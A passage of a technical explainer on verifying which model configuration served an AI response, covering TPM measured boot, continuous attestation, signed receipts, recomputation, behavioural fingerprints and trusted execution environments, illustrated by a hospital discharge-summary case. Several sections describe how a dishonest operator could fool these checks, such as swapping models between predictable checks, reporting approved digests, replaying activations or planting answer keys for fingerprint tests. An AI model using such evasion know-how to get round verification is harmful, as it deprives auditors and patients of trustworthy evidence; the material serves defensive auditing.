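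The formula also assumes that changes are timed independently of the checks. This assumption can fail even when everyone is honest. If a maintenance job switches to a backup model from 1:00 to 1:30 every night, a check at 2:00 will never catch the switch.

An operator who knows when the checks will happen can cheat by loading a cheaper model straight after each one and restoring the approved model just before the next. The checks then have no chance of detecting the swap, however many days this continues.

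Unpredictable checks make that harder because the operator can no longer choose a safe moment. If checks happen at random, on average once every T minutes, the chance that at least one falls within a change of length d is 1 − e^(−d/T). For a two-minute change and an average of ten minutes between checks, that gives 18%, slightly less than with the fixed schedule. But if the operator's changes total one hour, the chance that at least one check falls within them is 99.8%.

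That figure holds only if the operator can't react once a check begins. But the check request arrives at the operator's own machine, which could restore a short prompt before answering. Checks on the main server, however frequent, also don't show that a request went to the backup machine.

### An operator can repeat the approved digest

All these percentages also depend on the measuring program reporting the true digest. Like the verifier, the operator knows the approved digest, so a dishonest operator can replace the measuring program with one that always prints that digest, whatever model is loaded.

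A nonce doesn't solve this problem. If the investigator sends one and asks for a hash of it combined with the weights, the hospital can't have prepared the answer in advance. But it can keep the approved weights on disk, use them to compute the correct answer, and continue to serve patients with the 4-bit copy in GPU memory. The answer proves only that the hospital still has the approved weights.

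Other additions fail for similar reasons. The hospital can sign a false report with its own key. It can publish correct source code for the measuring program and run a different program. A second program could measure the first, but the hospital controls that one too, along with any others it adds. In the TDX study, the hardware's measurement exposed the modified program, not the program's own report.

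Local measurements still catch honest mistakes, but for a verifier who suspects the operator, more frequent reports from the same program add almost nothing.

### Checking software by timing it

In the early 2000s, researchers tried to solve this problem without special hardware. They reasoned that a modified machine might be able to fake an answer, but would take longer than an unmodified machine would need to compute the real one.

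In 2004, Arvind Seshadri and colleagues presented SWATT, a system for checking the memory of small embedded devices. The verifier sends a random number, which the device uses to choose a long, unpredictable sequence of memory locations. The device combines the contents of those locations into a checksum and returns it. The verifier has a copy of the expected memory contents, so it can compute the same checksum for comparison. It also measures how long the device took to respond.

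If an attacker has altered part of the memory, the device must keep the original contents elsewhere to produce the right checksum, and must test before each read whether the chosen location is in the altered part. Each test takes a little extra time, and over a very large number of reads the delay becomes long enough for the verifier to notice.

Pioneer (2005) applied the idea to ordinary computers. Its checksum covers the checking code itself. Once that code passes the timing test, it measures and starts the program the verifier wants to run.

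Both systems rely on conditions that an operator across a network can break. The verifier has to know the exact processor and the fastest way to compute the checksum on it, since otherwise the attacker can use a faster method to hide the extra work. Network delay also matters. If it varies by 20 milliseconds and cheating adds only 5, the verifier can't tell from one measurement whether the machine cheated or the connection was slow. The verifier can increase the delay from cheating by asking for a longer checksum.

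A longer checksum doesn't help if the machine forwards the challenge to a faster computer that holds the original memory contents. That computer can return the correct answer in time, and the more work there is to do, the more time it saves. Pioneer has to assume that the machine cannot get such help during the test, which is reasonable for one device connected directly to the verifier on a laboratory bench, but not for an operator with many other servers.

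### Records that later software cannot rewrite

A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) offers a stronger basis. It is a small security component, often a separate chip, with its own signing key and a set of protected registers. Software can't write whatever it likes into these registers. It can only add a new measurement m to the current value r, and the TPM computes

new r = H(r ‖ m)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined together. Suppose the machine records an approved program and then an altered one. The altered program's digest is now part of the register's value. To hide it, an attacker would have to find further measurements that turn the register back into the expected value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

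In *measured boot*, this record begins as the machine starts. The firmware, which is the first software to run, hashes the next program and adds the digest to a register before handing over control. That program does the same for the one after it, until the operating system's kernel is running. A tampered kernel can't remove its own digest, because the previous program recorded it before the kernel ran. Every later measurement depends on the first, so the verifier has to trust the component that takes the first one.

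On Linux, the *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA) can continue the record after startup. The kernel hashes programs and libraries before running them, along with any other files the administrator's policy names. It writes each digest to a log and adds it to a TPM register. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the log with a signed copy of the register. If hashing the log entries in order produces the signed value, nobody has deleted or altered an entry. IMA can also detect some possible changes in the check-to-use gap, because it records a violation when a program opens a measured file for writing while another program is still reading it.

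Suppose an intruder replaces the hospital's measuring program on 11 March. With a suitable policy, the kernel records the replacement's digest before running it, and the intruder can't remove that entry from the register. But restarting the machine clears the register, so an intruder who first restores the original program can produce a clean new record. The verifier therefore has to collect signed records regularly. A modern TPM also includes a count of restarts in its signed statements, so the verifier could detect a restart that the hospital had not reported.

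Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* that IMA may miss scripts that a running program loads and code that it generates. This matters for AI services because developers write much of the serving software in Python. The kernel measures the Python interpreter as a program but may treat the scripts as ordinary data.

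Model weights are also data, and hashing them all at startup can take a long time. Spina and colleagues recommend storing them with *authenticated encryption*, which makes decryption fail if anyone has changed the encrypted file. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so this avoids a separate pass for hashing.

Most importantly for the hospital, IMA records files when programs load them, so it doesn't record a change that the settings page makes to the prompt in memory or in a database. An attacker who later takes over the kernel can stop IMA from adding entries, although the earlier ones remain. A TPM doesn't prevent administrators from accessing a running program's memory, but trusted execution environments are designed to.

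### MITRE's three layers

Spina and colleagues propose closing some of these gaps by checking the system throughout its life. Their framework comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The May 2026 version is a draft, and Rogers (2026) reports in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* that it was still open for public review in September. Rogers runs Invary, which sells this kind of runtime checking, so the article is not an independent assessment.

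The framework applies to services inside trusted execution environments and divides the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Question | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine protected environment with approved firmware? | A report signed by the hardware, with measurements of the startup process | Mainly at startup |
| Image | Is the loaded software what the operator intended? | Digests of software packages, signatures and IMA's startup log | At startup and when software packages start or stop |
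| Runtime | Has the system stayed intact, and is it behaving as expected? | Checks of the kernel, new IMA entries, running programs and network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

If any layer fails, the system loses its trusted status. The framework recommends releasing the keys for the service's data only while the checks pass, so that a failed system can no longer read that data. Unusual behaviour can produce an alert without an immediate shutdown, which gives operators time to learn what is normal. The system also counts as failed if its reports stop for too long, and the recommended limit is twice the checking interval. A verifier should also be able to request a check at any time.

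The design addresses the problem of repeated digests in several ways. The program that judges the evidence runs inside the protected environment or right beside it. Another component publishes the results, signed with a key identified in the hardware evidence. The results also go into a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The platform's vendor sets the approved values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and the operator's administrators can't override them.

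However, the operator still sets many of the rules for the application itself. The hospital would choose the approved digest of its prompt and decide what counts as normal behaviour, so a dishonest hospital could approve a bad prompt and then pass every check. The investigator therefore needs to see the approved values and who signed them, as well as the results of the checks.

The AI-specific controls cover the weights, system prompts, filter rules and the sources from which the service may fetch documents. The framework recommends keeping prompts and filter rules in separate files so that IMA can measure each one when the software loads it. For document search, a signed list names the permitted sources, and a connection to any other source raises an alert. If someone changes the documents at a permitted address, the connection looks the same and raises no alert. To detect that change, the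 list also has to include digests of the documents, and someone has to check the documents against them.

Even with runtime monitoring, the basic kernel checks can miss some ways of redirecting the kernel's functions, and an attacker who stays within normal behaviour may not trigger an alert. Spina and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only data, such as a value in memory that marks a user as an administrator. The program keeps running the same code, so the monitoring has nothing unusual to detect.

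The prompt edit of 11 March is similar. The settings page is an approved feature, and the server runs the same programs and contacts the same machines. The runtime checks could therefore pass every minute from 11 to 19 March while the line about stopped drugs was missing.

The hospital can avoid this by removing the live edit. Similarly, the finished service in the TDX study had no command for switching its adapter off or setting the adapter's strength to zero. The hospital could put the prompt in the read-only system image and disable the settings page. To change one line, staff would then have to build a new image, get it approved and restart the service. That is slower when a doctor asks for shorter letters, but the next startup measurement would cover the new prompt.

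## Linking a response to a configuration: receipts, recomputation and fingerprints

Suppose the hospital has followed every step so far. Its main server runs from a read-only image, the TPM's record is clean, and all the digests match the root approved on 2 March. A router, the program that assigns each request to a machine, still sends the request of 19 March to the backup machine with the 4-bit copy. The summary therefore did not come from the approved configuration, even though every measurement of the main server is accurate.

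Measuring both machines helps only if the investigator knows the backup exists and can tell which one answered. A company can set up the same arrangement to cheat, with one approved server for inspectors and cheaper machines for most customers.

### Requests that reach the wrong server

Misrouting also happens by accident, even at companies that serve their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the service behind its Claude models. One began on 5 August 2025, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of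 the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted and got a worse answer.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too. Some users therefore had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's quality tests missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began. Digests of both groups of servers could have matched their intended values throughout that month.

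Even when models run on a single machine, it can be unclear which weights served a request. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a set of experiments on financial AI agents, includes a test that ran two small models with Ollama, a program for running models locally. Before and after each turn, the digests in Ollama's inventory matched a list that Khatchadourian had frozen in advance. But the requests named each model by a mutable tag, which can be reassigned to different weights. Khatchadourian therefore concludes that the matching inventories do not establish which weights served any individual request.

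### What a receipt contains

The missing piece is a record made for each response. A *receipt* is a signed record that names a request, a response and a configuration digest. If the hospital's software had issued one on 19 March, it might have looked like this, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request digest | 5d20 | Identifies the exact notes and instructions that the ward's software sent |
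| Response digest | e81b | Identifies the exact draft that came back |
| Configuration digest | b19e | Identifies the configuration that wrote the draft |
| Nonce | 9c63 | Ties the receipt to this request, so that nobody can reuse an older one |
| Time | 19 March, 14:07 | Places the response among the known changes to the service |
| Key identity | Discharge service, backup machine | Tells the verifier which public key to use |
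| Signature | 64 bytes | Covers all the fields above |

The root approved for the main server on 2 March was, say, 77c4. The receipt contains b19e, the digest of the backup machine's configuration. If the receipt is accurate, the investigator can tell within minutes that the response came from that configuration.

The hospital has to keep the request and the draft as well as their digests. It should store the draft as the model wrote it, because if the physician edits the text before signing, the final letter will have a different digest.

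Other software often alters a request on its way to the model, as when a gateway fills in missing settings or removes a patient's name. *AEX*, the design for signed records of model requests and responses, handles this by letting the client choose which fields the receipt covers. If the client lists only certain fields, the receipt also records which of those were absent, so nobody can add an extra set of instructions under a listed name without detection. A trusted gateway that rewrites the request signs its own record of the request's digests before and after the change.

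Many services send a response in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a chain, using a hash function H much as a TPM does to update its registers:

new chain value = H(old chain value ‖ H(piece number ‖ piece))

The chain starts from the request digest (the full formula also adds fixed labels). Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. A client can also require a receipt, and a server that can't produce one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

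AEX's stated non-goals include proving which weights or hardware the provider used, whether there were hidden prompts or document searches, and whether the answer is true. Leaving out the weights makes sense, because a client can recompute the request and response digests from its own copies and recognise its own nonce, but it cannot check a configuration digest, which comes from inside the operator's system.

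That field can be wrong even when everyone is honest. The program that writes the receipts might copy the configuration digest from a file saved on 2 March instead of measuring the live settings. Every receipt from the main server after the prompt edit of 11 March would then still contain the old digest, 77c4, under a valid signature.

A receipt doesn't guarantee that its statement is true, because a dishonest hospital can sign 77c4 for a summary that the backup machine wrote. The receipt is still useful because it makes the hospital responsible for one precise statement. The hospital can't give the investigator one account and its insurer another, and if server logs later contradict the receipt, the investigator holds a signed false statement.

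They do so only if the hospital can't replace them after the bleed. It could send each receipt to the family doctor with the letter. It could also combine each day's receipts in a Merkle tree and have an outside service timestamp the root, which costs almost nothing and discloses no patient data.

### Adding the machine's state to the record

A TPM can sign its registers together with a short piece of data that a program supplies, and the signed result is called a *quote*. Sokolov used a quote to tie an AI agent's result to the state of the machine, in an experiment on a single computer with an emulated TPM. The supplied data was a hash covering the agent's result and the verifier's nonce, and one register held a measurement that stood for the model.

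The quote passed when the result, nonce and registers were right. When Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the approved value. When Sokolov kept the quote but substituted a different result, the check failed, so nobody could later attach another text to a valid quote.

The experiment shows that the binding works as a protocol, but it provides little evidence about real machines. The chip was implemented in software, the agent's record was synthetic, and the "model" was a labelled digest instead of a measurement of real weights.

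Even a real TPM chip would not by itself prove which machine generated a response, because it signs whatever data a program gives it. In the two-server case, the backup machine could write the summary and pass its digest to the main server, whose TPM would sign it alongside correct register values. The verifier also needs to know that the measured software signs only text it generated and that no other program can use the key. Receipts signed inside protected hardware are meant to provide this assurance.

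### Why the same request gives different results

A verifier who has the model need not rely on the operator's signature. In *recomputation*, the verifier runs the request again on the claimed configuration and compares the results. But even an honest server may not give the same answer twice.

Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

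A GPU adds thousands of such numbers at a time. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch, which is the group of requests the server processes together. The batch depends on how busy the service is. Some models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones. Tiny differences in the sums can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and so change all the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters ran the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although the software always chose the most likely token.

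Thinking Machines Lab also showed that GPU routines can remove these differences by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the model, software and type of GPU are also the same, the results are identical, and the verifier only has to check that they are equal. A hospital with one server could use this method. Karvonen and colleagues expect that larger services, which mix several kinds of GPU and software, will still need a comparison that allows for small differences.

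The verifier can make this comparison without generating the text again, by giving the model the request and the finished response together and reading off what it would have predicted at each position. Because each prediction is based on the operator's own preceding words, one near-tie can't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is also faster, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a known text at once but has to generate new ones one after another. Karvonen and colleagues say that a GPU often processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way as it does when generating text.

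### Comparing activations within a tolerance

One approach compares the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. The operator sends a compressed sample of these with the response, and the verifier recomputes the activations to check the sample. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, once every 32 new tokens.

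The method uses the 128 largest activations because rounding mostly disturbs small values. In a test with 2,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations and for 91.5% of all 4,096. To save space, the method stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through the 128 values. The record is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations.

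The verifier accepts the response if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where they agree, the remaining digits are close enough on average. Ong and colleagues tested three models on several types of GPU, changing the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and report no false alarms and no missed changes. Karvonen and colleagues dispute that this extends to small changes such as quantization, the conversion of weights to fewer bits, arguing that a single tolerance loose enough for every model lets such changes through. The hospital's 4-bit copy is quantized, so a TOPLOC pass would not settle whether the backup machine wrote the letter.

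A dishonest operator can also evade the comparison of activations. It can generate the text with any model, run the approved model over the finished text once, and send the activations from that run, which will match perfectly. The check therefore shows that the approved model processed the text, but not that it generated any of it.

### Comparing tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token, in a method they call Token-DiFR. Most serving software gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, which is higher for likelier tokens. It adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

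zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a random number generator, and a starting number, the *seed*, determines everything the generator produces. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, and their totals differ only through rounding. Here is an invented example at the hospital's temperature of 0.2:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
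| "continue" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| "stop" | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

With this seed, the approved configuration picks "stop". If the summary contains "continue", the verifier records a gap of 0.3, the difference between the two totals. Rounding would have to shift the totals by that much to explain the choice. A matching token has a gap of zero.

The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs from trusted machines. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 output tokens, the method separated a 4-bit model from the approved one with an AUC above 0.999. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen sample from the 4-bit model scores worse than one from the approved model, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

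Three hundred tokens is a little over 200 words, so one long discharge summary might be enough to reveal the 4-bit copy. Smaller changes need more text. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect every change they tried, including a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1. That increase was harder to detect in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because the two types already gave different results. For changes of this size, the verifier has to pool many responses, and the verdict applies only to the pool as a whole.

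The same method can expose faults in how a server picks tokens. Anthropic's postmortem describes a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. A check on activations alone would miss this bug because the model's computation was correct until token selection.

Karvonen and colleagues also offer an activation-based method that detected 4-bit models from only two tokens. It needs no shared seed, but like TOPLOC it can't show that the approved model generated the text.

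To recompute the summary of 19 March, the investigator would need:

- the exact weights, and a GPU that can run them;
- the whole context, including the system prompt, the chat template, the patient's notes and every laboratory result the tool returned that day;
- the response as tokens, because the same text can sometimes be split in more than one way;
- the sampling settings and the seed;
- trusted serving software, and enough honest runs to set the tolerance.

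At temperature zero, the seed has no effect because there is no noise. Karvonen and colleagues used this to spot-check commercial providers of an open Llama model. At any other temperature, the two sides have to fix the seed before the response, for instance by deriving it from the nonce. Otherwise the operator could try different seeds until one produced a short answer.

If the hospital had kept all this, the investigator could test each suspected configuration: the approved one, the one with the shortened prompt, and the 4-bit copy. The gaps should be close to zero for the configuration that produced the summary and larger for the others, probably especially at the word "continue". Which machine did the work then hardly matters, because the investigator has shown whether the approved configuration would have produced this text from these notes.

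Customers can't recompute a response if the company keeps the model's weights secret, so the company has to let an auditor do it. The auditor also sees the full requests, which in a hospital include patients' records.

### How many responses to check

Nobody has to recompute every response. If an operator substitutes a share p of its responses, and a verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one substitute is

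P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% share and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The next table gives the chance for other numbers.

| Share substituted | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a fraction p of responses is affected, about 3/p random checks give 95% confidence of including at least one of them. The total number of responses hardly matters, so 300 checks are as informative for a service with a million responses a day as for one with ten thousand. Anthropic's misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests, and at that rate 300 random checks would have had a 91% chance of including an affected request.

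The formula assumes a reliable check. If the check catches only half of the substitutes, the 95% falls to 78%. False alarms are a bigger problem. With 1% of responses substituted, 300 checks will on average include three substitutes. A check that wrongly flags 1% of genuine responses will add about three false alarms, and the verifier can't tell which are which. Rechecking the flagged responses with more text or a second method can separate the two.

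The sample also has to be random and unknown to the operator in advance. The verifier should draw it after the operator has issued its receipts, from a list of every response. An operator could leave substituted responses off the list, but a customer who holds a receipt can show that an entry is missing. Test requests from the verifier's own account are a poor replacement for this sample, because sticky routing like Anthropic's may send them all to the same healthy server.

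*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on computers belonging to many outside contributors, used random checks to deter invalid work. Contributors sent TOPLOC records with the text they generated, without knowing which text would be checked. The project rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work. It reported that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

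Random checks protect a service's patients as a group, but if the sample misses the summary of 19 March, the investigator still has to examine that summary.

### Identifying a model by its answers

Customers who have neither the weights nor the operator's cooperation can still use a *behavioural fingerprint*, a statistical test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions.

Past findings give reason to test which model a provider is running. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, where an endpoint is an address at which one provider offers one model. The outputs of 11 endpoints were statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights. Karvonen and colleagues mention sellers of the open model Kimi K2 whose tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. AEX cites an audit of unofficial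 resellers in which 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a model identity check.

Bruckner's test works because language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often and Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often. Bruckner gave 165 models ten of these tasks in four languages, such as picking a number, a colour or an animal, or flipping a coin. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

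To test a claim, Bruckner compares how often each answer occurs at the endpoint and in a trusted reference. A stricter threshold rejects more genuine models, and a looser one accepts more impostors. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 questions.

A test with a 7.3% error rate can pick out endpoints for a closer look, but it is not accurate enough to support an accusation. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which ten are fraudulent. The test will catch about nine of the ten and also flag about 72 honest ones. There could be more false alarms than this, because honest providers of the same model differ from one another. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers, each pair offering the same model, and found that ten pairs differed more than some pairs of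 different models do.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) uses requests such as "Name a smell" and asks which of 94 known models is most likely to have given the answers. For each model m and each answer, Parikh estimates a probability:

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

Here n is how often model m gave that answer before, N is how many answers to that question it has on record, and V is the number of different answers from all the models combined, plus one. Suppose one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight, another said it zero times out of eight, and V is 20. The estimates are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. Each model's total score is the sum of the logarithms of its estimates over all the questions.

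Forty answers, one to each question, were enough to identify the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Adding a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

Parikh then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Ninety-two were identified as the model they claimed to be. The other four had different explanations, as far as Parikh could find any:

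- An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2. Other providers' copies of K2.5 did the same when Parikh turned off their reasoning mode, so this was probably a difference in settings.
- Endpoints for Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave unstable results, and Parikh left both cases open.
- An endpoint for Llama 4 Maverick answered like Gemma 4, a model from Google. Maverick came 91st among the 94 candidates.

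In the Maverick case, Parikh had two more pieces of evidence. The endpoint answered "Gemma 4" in two of three attempts when asked for its name. It also charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages, which are exactly the counts Gemma's tokenizer gives, while Maverick's gives 15, 40 and 21. Parikh concluded that the provider was serving Gemma 4 under Maverick's name. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and the endpoint had disappeared from the marketplace by 20 October 2026.

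Customers had no easy way to notice. When Parikh asked OpenRouter for Maverick without choosing a provider, the billed token counts for four of ten requests matched those of the endpoint that served Gemma.

The counts of 4 mismatches in 96 and 11 in 31 are not directly comparable, because the two audits tested different things. Parikh's tested which known model was closest, and a compressed copy or an added prompt usually leaves that unchanged. The Llama audit tested whether the outputs matched the published weights in every respect. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed, and 18 of those were still closest to the model they claimed.

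### Watching for changes, and the limits of fingerprints

Fingerprints can also show when a service changes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send an endpoint 800 short requests at regular intervals and compare the answers with an earlier set. In controlled tests with hourly fingerprints, they changed the model's family, version, serving software or number format, and each change showed up in the next fingerprint. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect.

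A monitor can detect a change even when the model is the same. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a service from the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. Such a monitor would give the hospital a useful outside check on its own digests, but questions about smells would be very unlikely to reveal that someone had deleted a line about stopped drugs. To detect that, the questions would have to include test cases with a stopped drug.

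Fingerprints cannot show what produced a particular response. They describe how a service answers the auditor's questions at the time of the test, but the investigator is asking about a different request on an earlier day. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test with 40 answers will include an average of 0.3 from that server, too few to affect the result. The summary itself doesn't identify the model either, since many models could have written the same sentence about a blood thinner.

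An operator can also prepare for the test. Parikh lists three ways: sending the published questions to the genuine model, hiding an answer key in the prompt, and training a cheaper model to imitate the answers. Bruckner expects that auditors can stay ahead by rewording their questions and mixing them with ordinary requests, but neither study tested this against a provider that was trying to cheat.

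### Opening a few entries of a committed trace

A verifier who wants evidence about one response, without running the whole model again, can check a small part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, start from the *trace*, the list of all the activations that the model computed for a request. Each activation follows from earlier ones:

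aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

The sum runs over the neurons that feed into neuron j, the w's are the model's weights, and φ is a fixed function. Suppose two neurons with values 2 and 3 feed into a third through weights of 0.5 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The third value has to be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4, so if the operator reports 5, recomputing the value shows that the report is false.

The check works as follows:

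1. The operator puts the whole trace in a Merkle tree and sends the root together with the response, which fixes every value.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The operator reveals its value and the values that feed into it, with the digests that prove they belong to the tree.
3. The verifier looks up the correct weights and checks the formula.
4. It picks one of the neurons that feed into the last one and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

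Checking isolated neurons would be simpler, but it works badly. When the researchers compared different models, the differences appeared mainly in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass even if the operator had run a different model. A path from output to input always goes through the later layers, and it ends at a value the operator can't invent.

This method adds milliseconds to the operator's work, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof of every step, but it gives the verifier a weaker guarantee. The security argument covers an operator who substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour from the approved one. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, no such substitute passed. The researchers also tried to forge traces that led from the true input to a false output, and the natural ways of doing so failed. They conjecture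 that forgery is hard in general but have not proved it. The argument does not cover a 4-bit copy that behaves almost like the original, so the method would suit a customer who suspects a much cheaper model better than it would suit the hospital's investigator.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two competing operators, at least one of whom is honest. If their answers differ, they compare their traces at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on. For a computation of a million steps, this finds the first step on which they differ in about 20 rounds, and the verifier computes only that step.

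In the main version, the verifier sees the opened values, which reveal something about the model. This does no harm for an open-weight model like the hospital's. A company with secret weights would have to hide the opened values with zero-knowledge techniques, which the researchers discuss as a possible addition.

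## Trusted execution environments: how they tie code, model and response together

A receipt that the hospital signs is only as reliable as the hospital, because the hospital holds the signing key and chooses the program that uses it. In a trusted execution environment, the hospital still owns the server and can switch it off, but the key exists only in a part of the machine that the hospital's administrators can't access. The processor also signs a statement identifying the software running there, so an outsider can find out which program holds the key.

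### A protected virtual machine and a protected GPU

Early TEEs protected a single program and had too little memory for most AI models. Newer ones protect a whole *virtual machine*, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Normally the software that manages virtual machines, called the *hypervisor*, can read and change everything in their memory, and so can any administrator who controls it. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks access from outside. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The hospital could run its usual operating system and serving software in either.

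A model with 32 billion parameters also needs a GPU, which has its own processor and memory. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode, and *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a virtual machine connects to it. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to one virtual machine, and the GPU signs a statement of its firmware and settings. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on secret keys and encrypt what they send each other, so the host can't read or alter the weights on their way to the GPU.

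On Intel TDX, a signed statement comes about in four steps:

1. When the host creates the virtual machine, a protected Intel component hashes its initial contents. The result is the *launch measurement*.
2. Later, a program inside the virtual machine asks for a report and supplies some data to include, such as the hash of a response.
3. The processor combines this data with the launch measurement and adds a check code, using a key that no software can read.
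4. The host passes the report to another protected program, which verifies the check code and signs the report. Intel certifies the signing key.

The host carries the report between steps 3 and 4, so it could lose it, but any change to the report would make the check fail. The signed result is a quote, like the one a TPM produces, except that the data can only come from inside the virtual machine, which the processor prevents the administrator from accessing.

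A launch measurement covers only the initial contents, and services load much of their software afterwards. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes two further kinds of measurement for that software. With the GPU's statement, a verifier can have four things to check:

| Signed value | When the machine records it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | At creation | The first software in the virtual machine's memory |
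| Policy digest | At creation | A list of the software packages, called containers, that may run |
| Runtime registers | During operation | Files that Linux's IMA logs as the system uses them |
| GPU statement | Before the model loads | The GPU's firmware, driver and confidential mode |

The host supplies the container policy, but a program inside the virtual machine hashes it, compares the result with the digest in the hardware's report, and starts only the containers the policy lists. If the hospital supplied a policy that permits the wrong software, a verifier who knows the right digest could detect it.

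### One request from start to finish

Suppose the hospital moves its discharge service to a confidential virtual machine with an H100. The ward's software, acting as the verifier, sends a patient's notes as follows:

1. It sends a nonce to the service.
2. The service, which has created a key pair inside the virtual machine, asks the processor for a quote that includes the nonce and its public key.
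3. The ward's software checks the signature against Intel's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
4. It sets up an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching secret key can complete.
5. It sends the notes through this connection and receives the draft.

Step 4 deals with the misrouted request of 19 March. Without it, the approved server could answer the nonce correctly and the router could still send the notes to the backup machine. Step 4 makes that connection fail, because the backup machine lacks the secret key and can't read the notes. Engineers call this arrangement *attested TLS*, after the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

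The protection ends where the encrypted connection ends. If the software in the approved virtual machine can forward requests to other machines, the response may come from a machine the verifier hasn't checked. The verifier therefore has to know both the digest of the measured software and what that software does.

### Where the approved value comes from

If the hospital supplies the approved measurement as well as the machine, a match shows only that the machine runs the software the hospital says it runs. Imamura notes that a digest identifies a program but can't show whether the program has a back door.

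The usual solution is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the prescribed way gets identical bytes. The investigator, or an expert working for them, can then read the published source code of the serving software, compile it, and calculate the measurement that a machine running that software should report. The hospital also has to publish the build settings, because a different compiler option can change the result, as Liu and Tsai found with compressed models. If the source code is secret but the compiled program is public, the investigator can still calculate the measurement, but working out what the program does is much harder.

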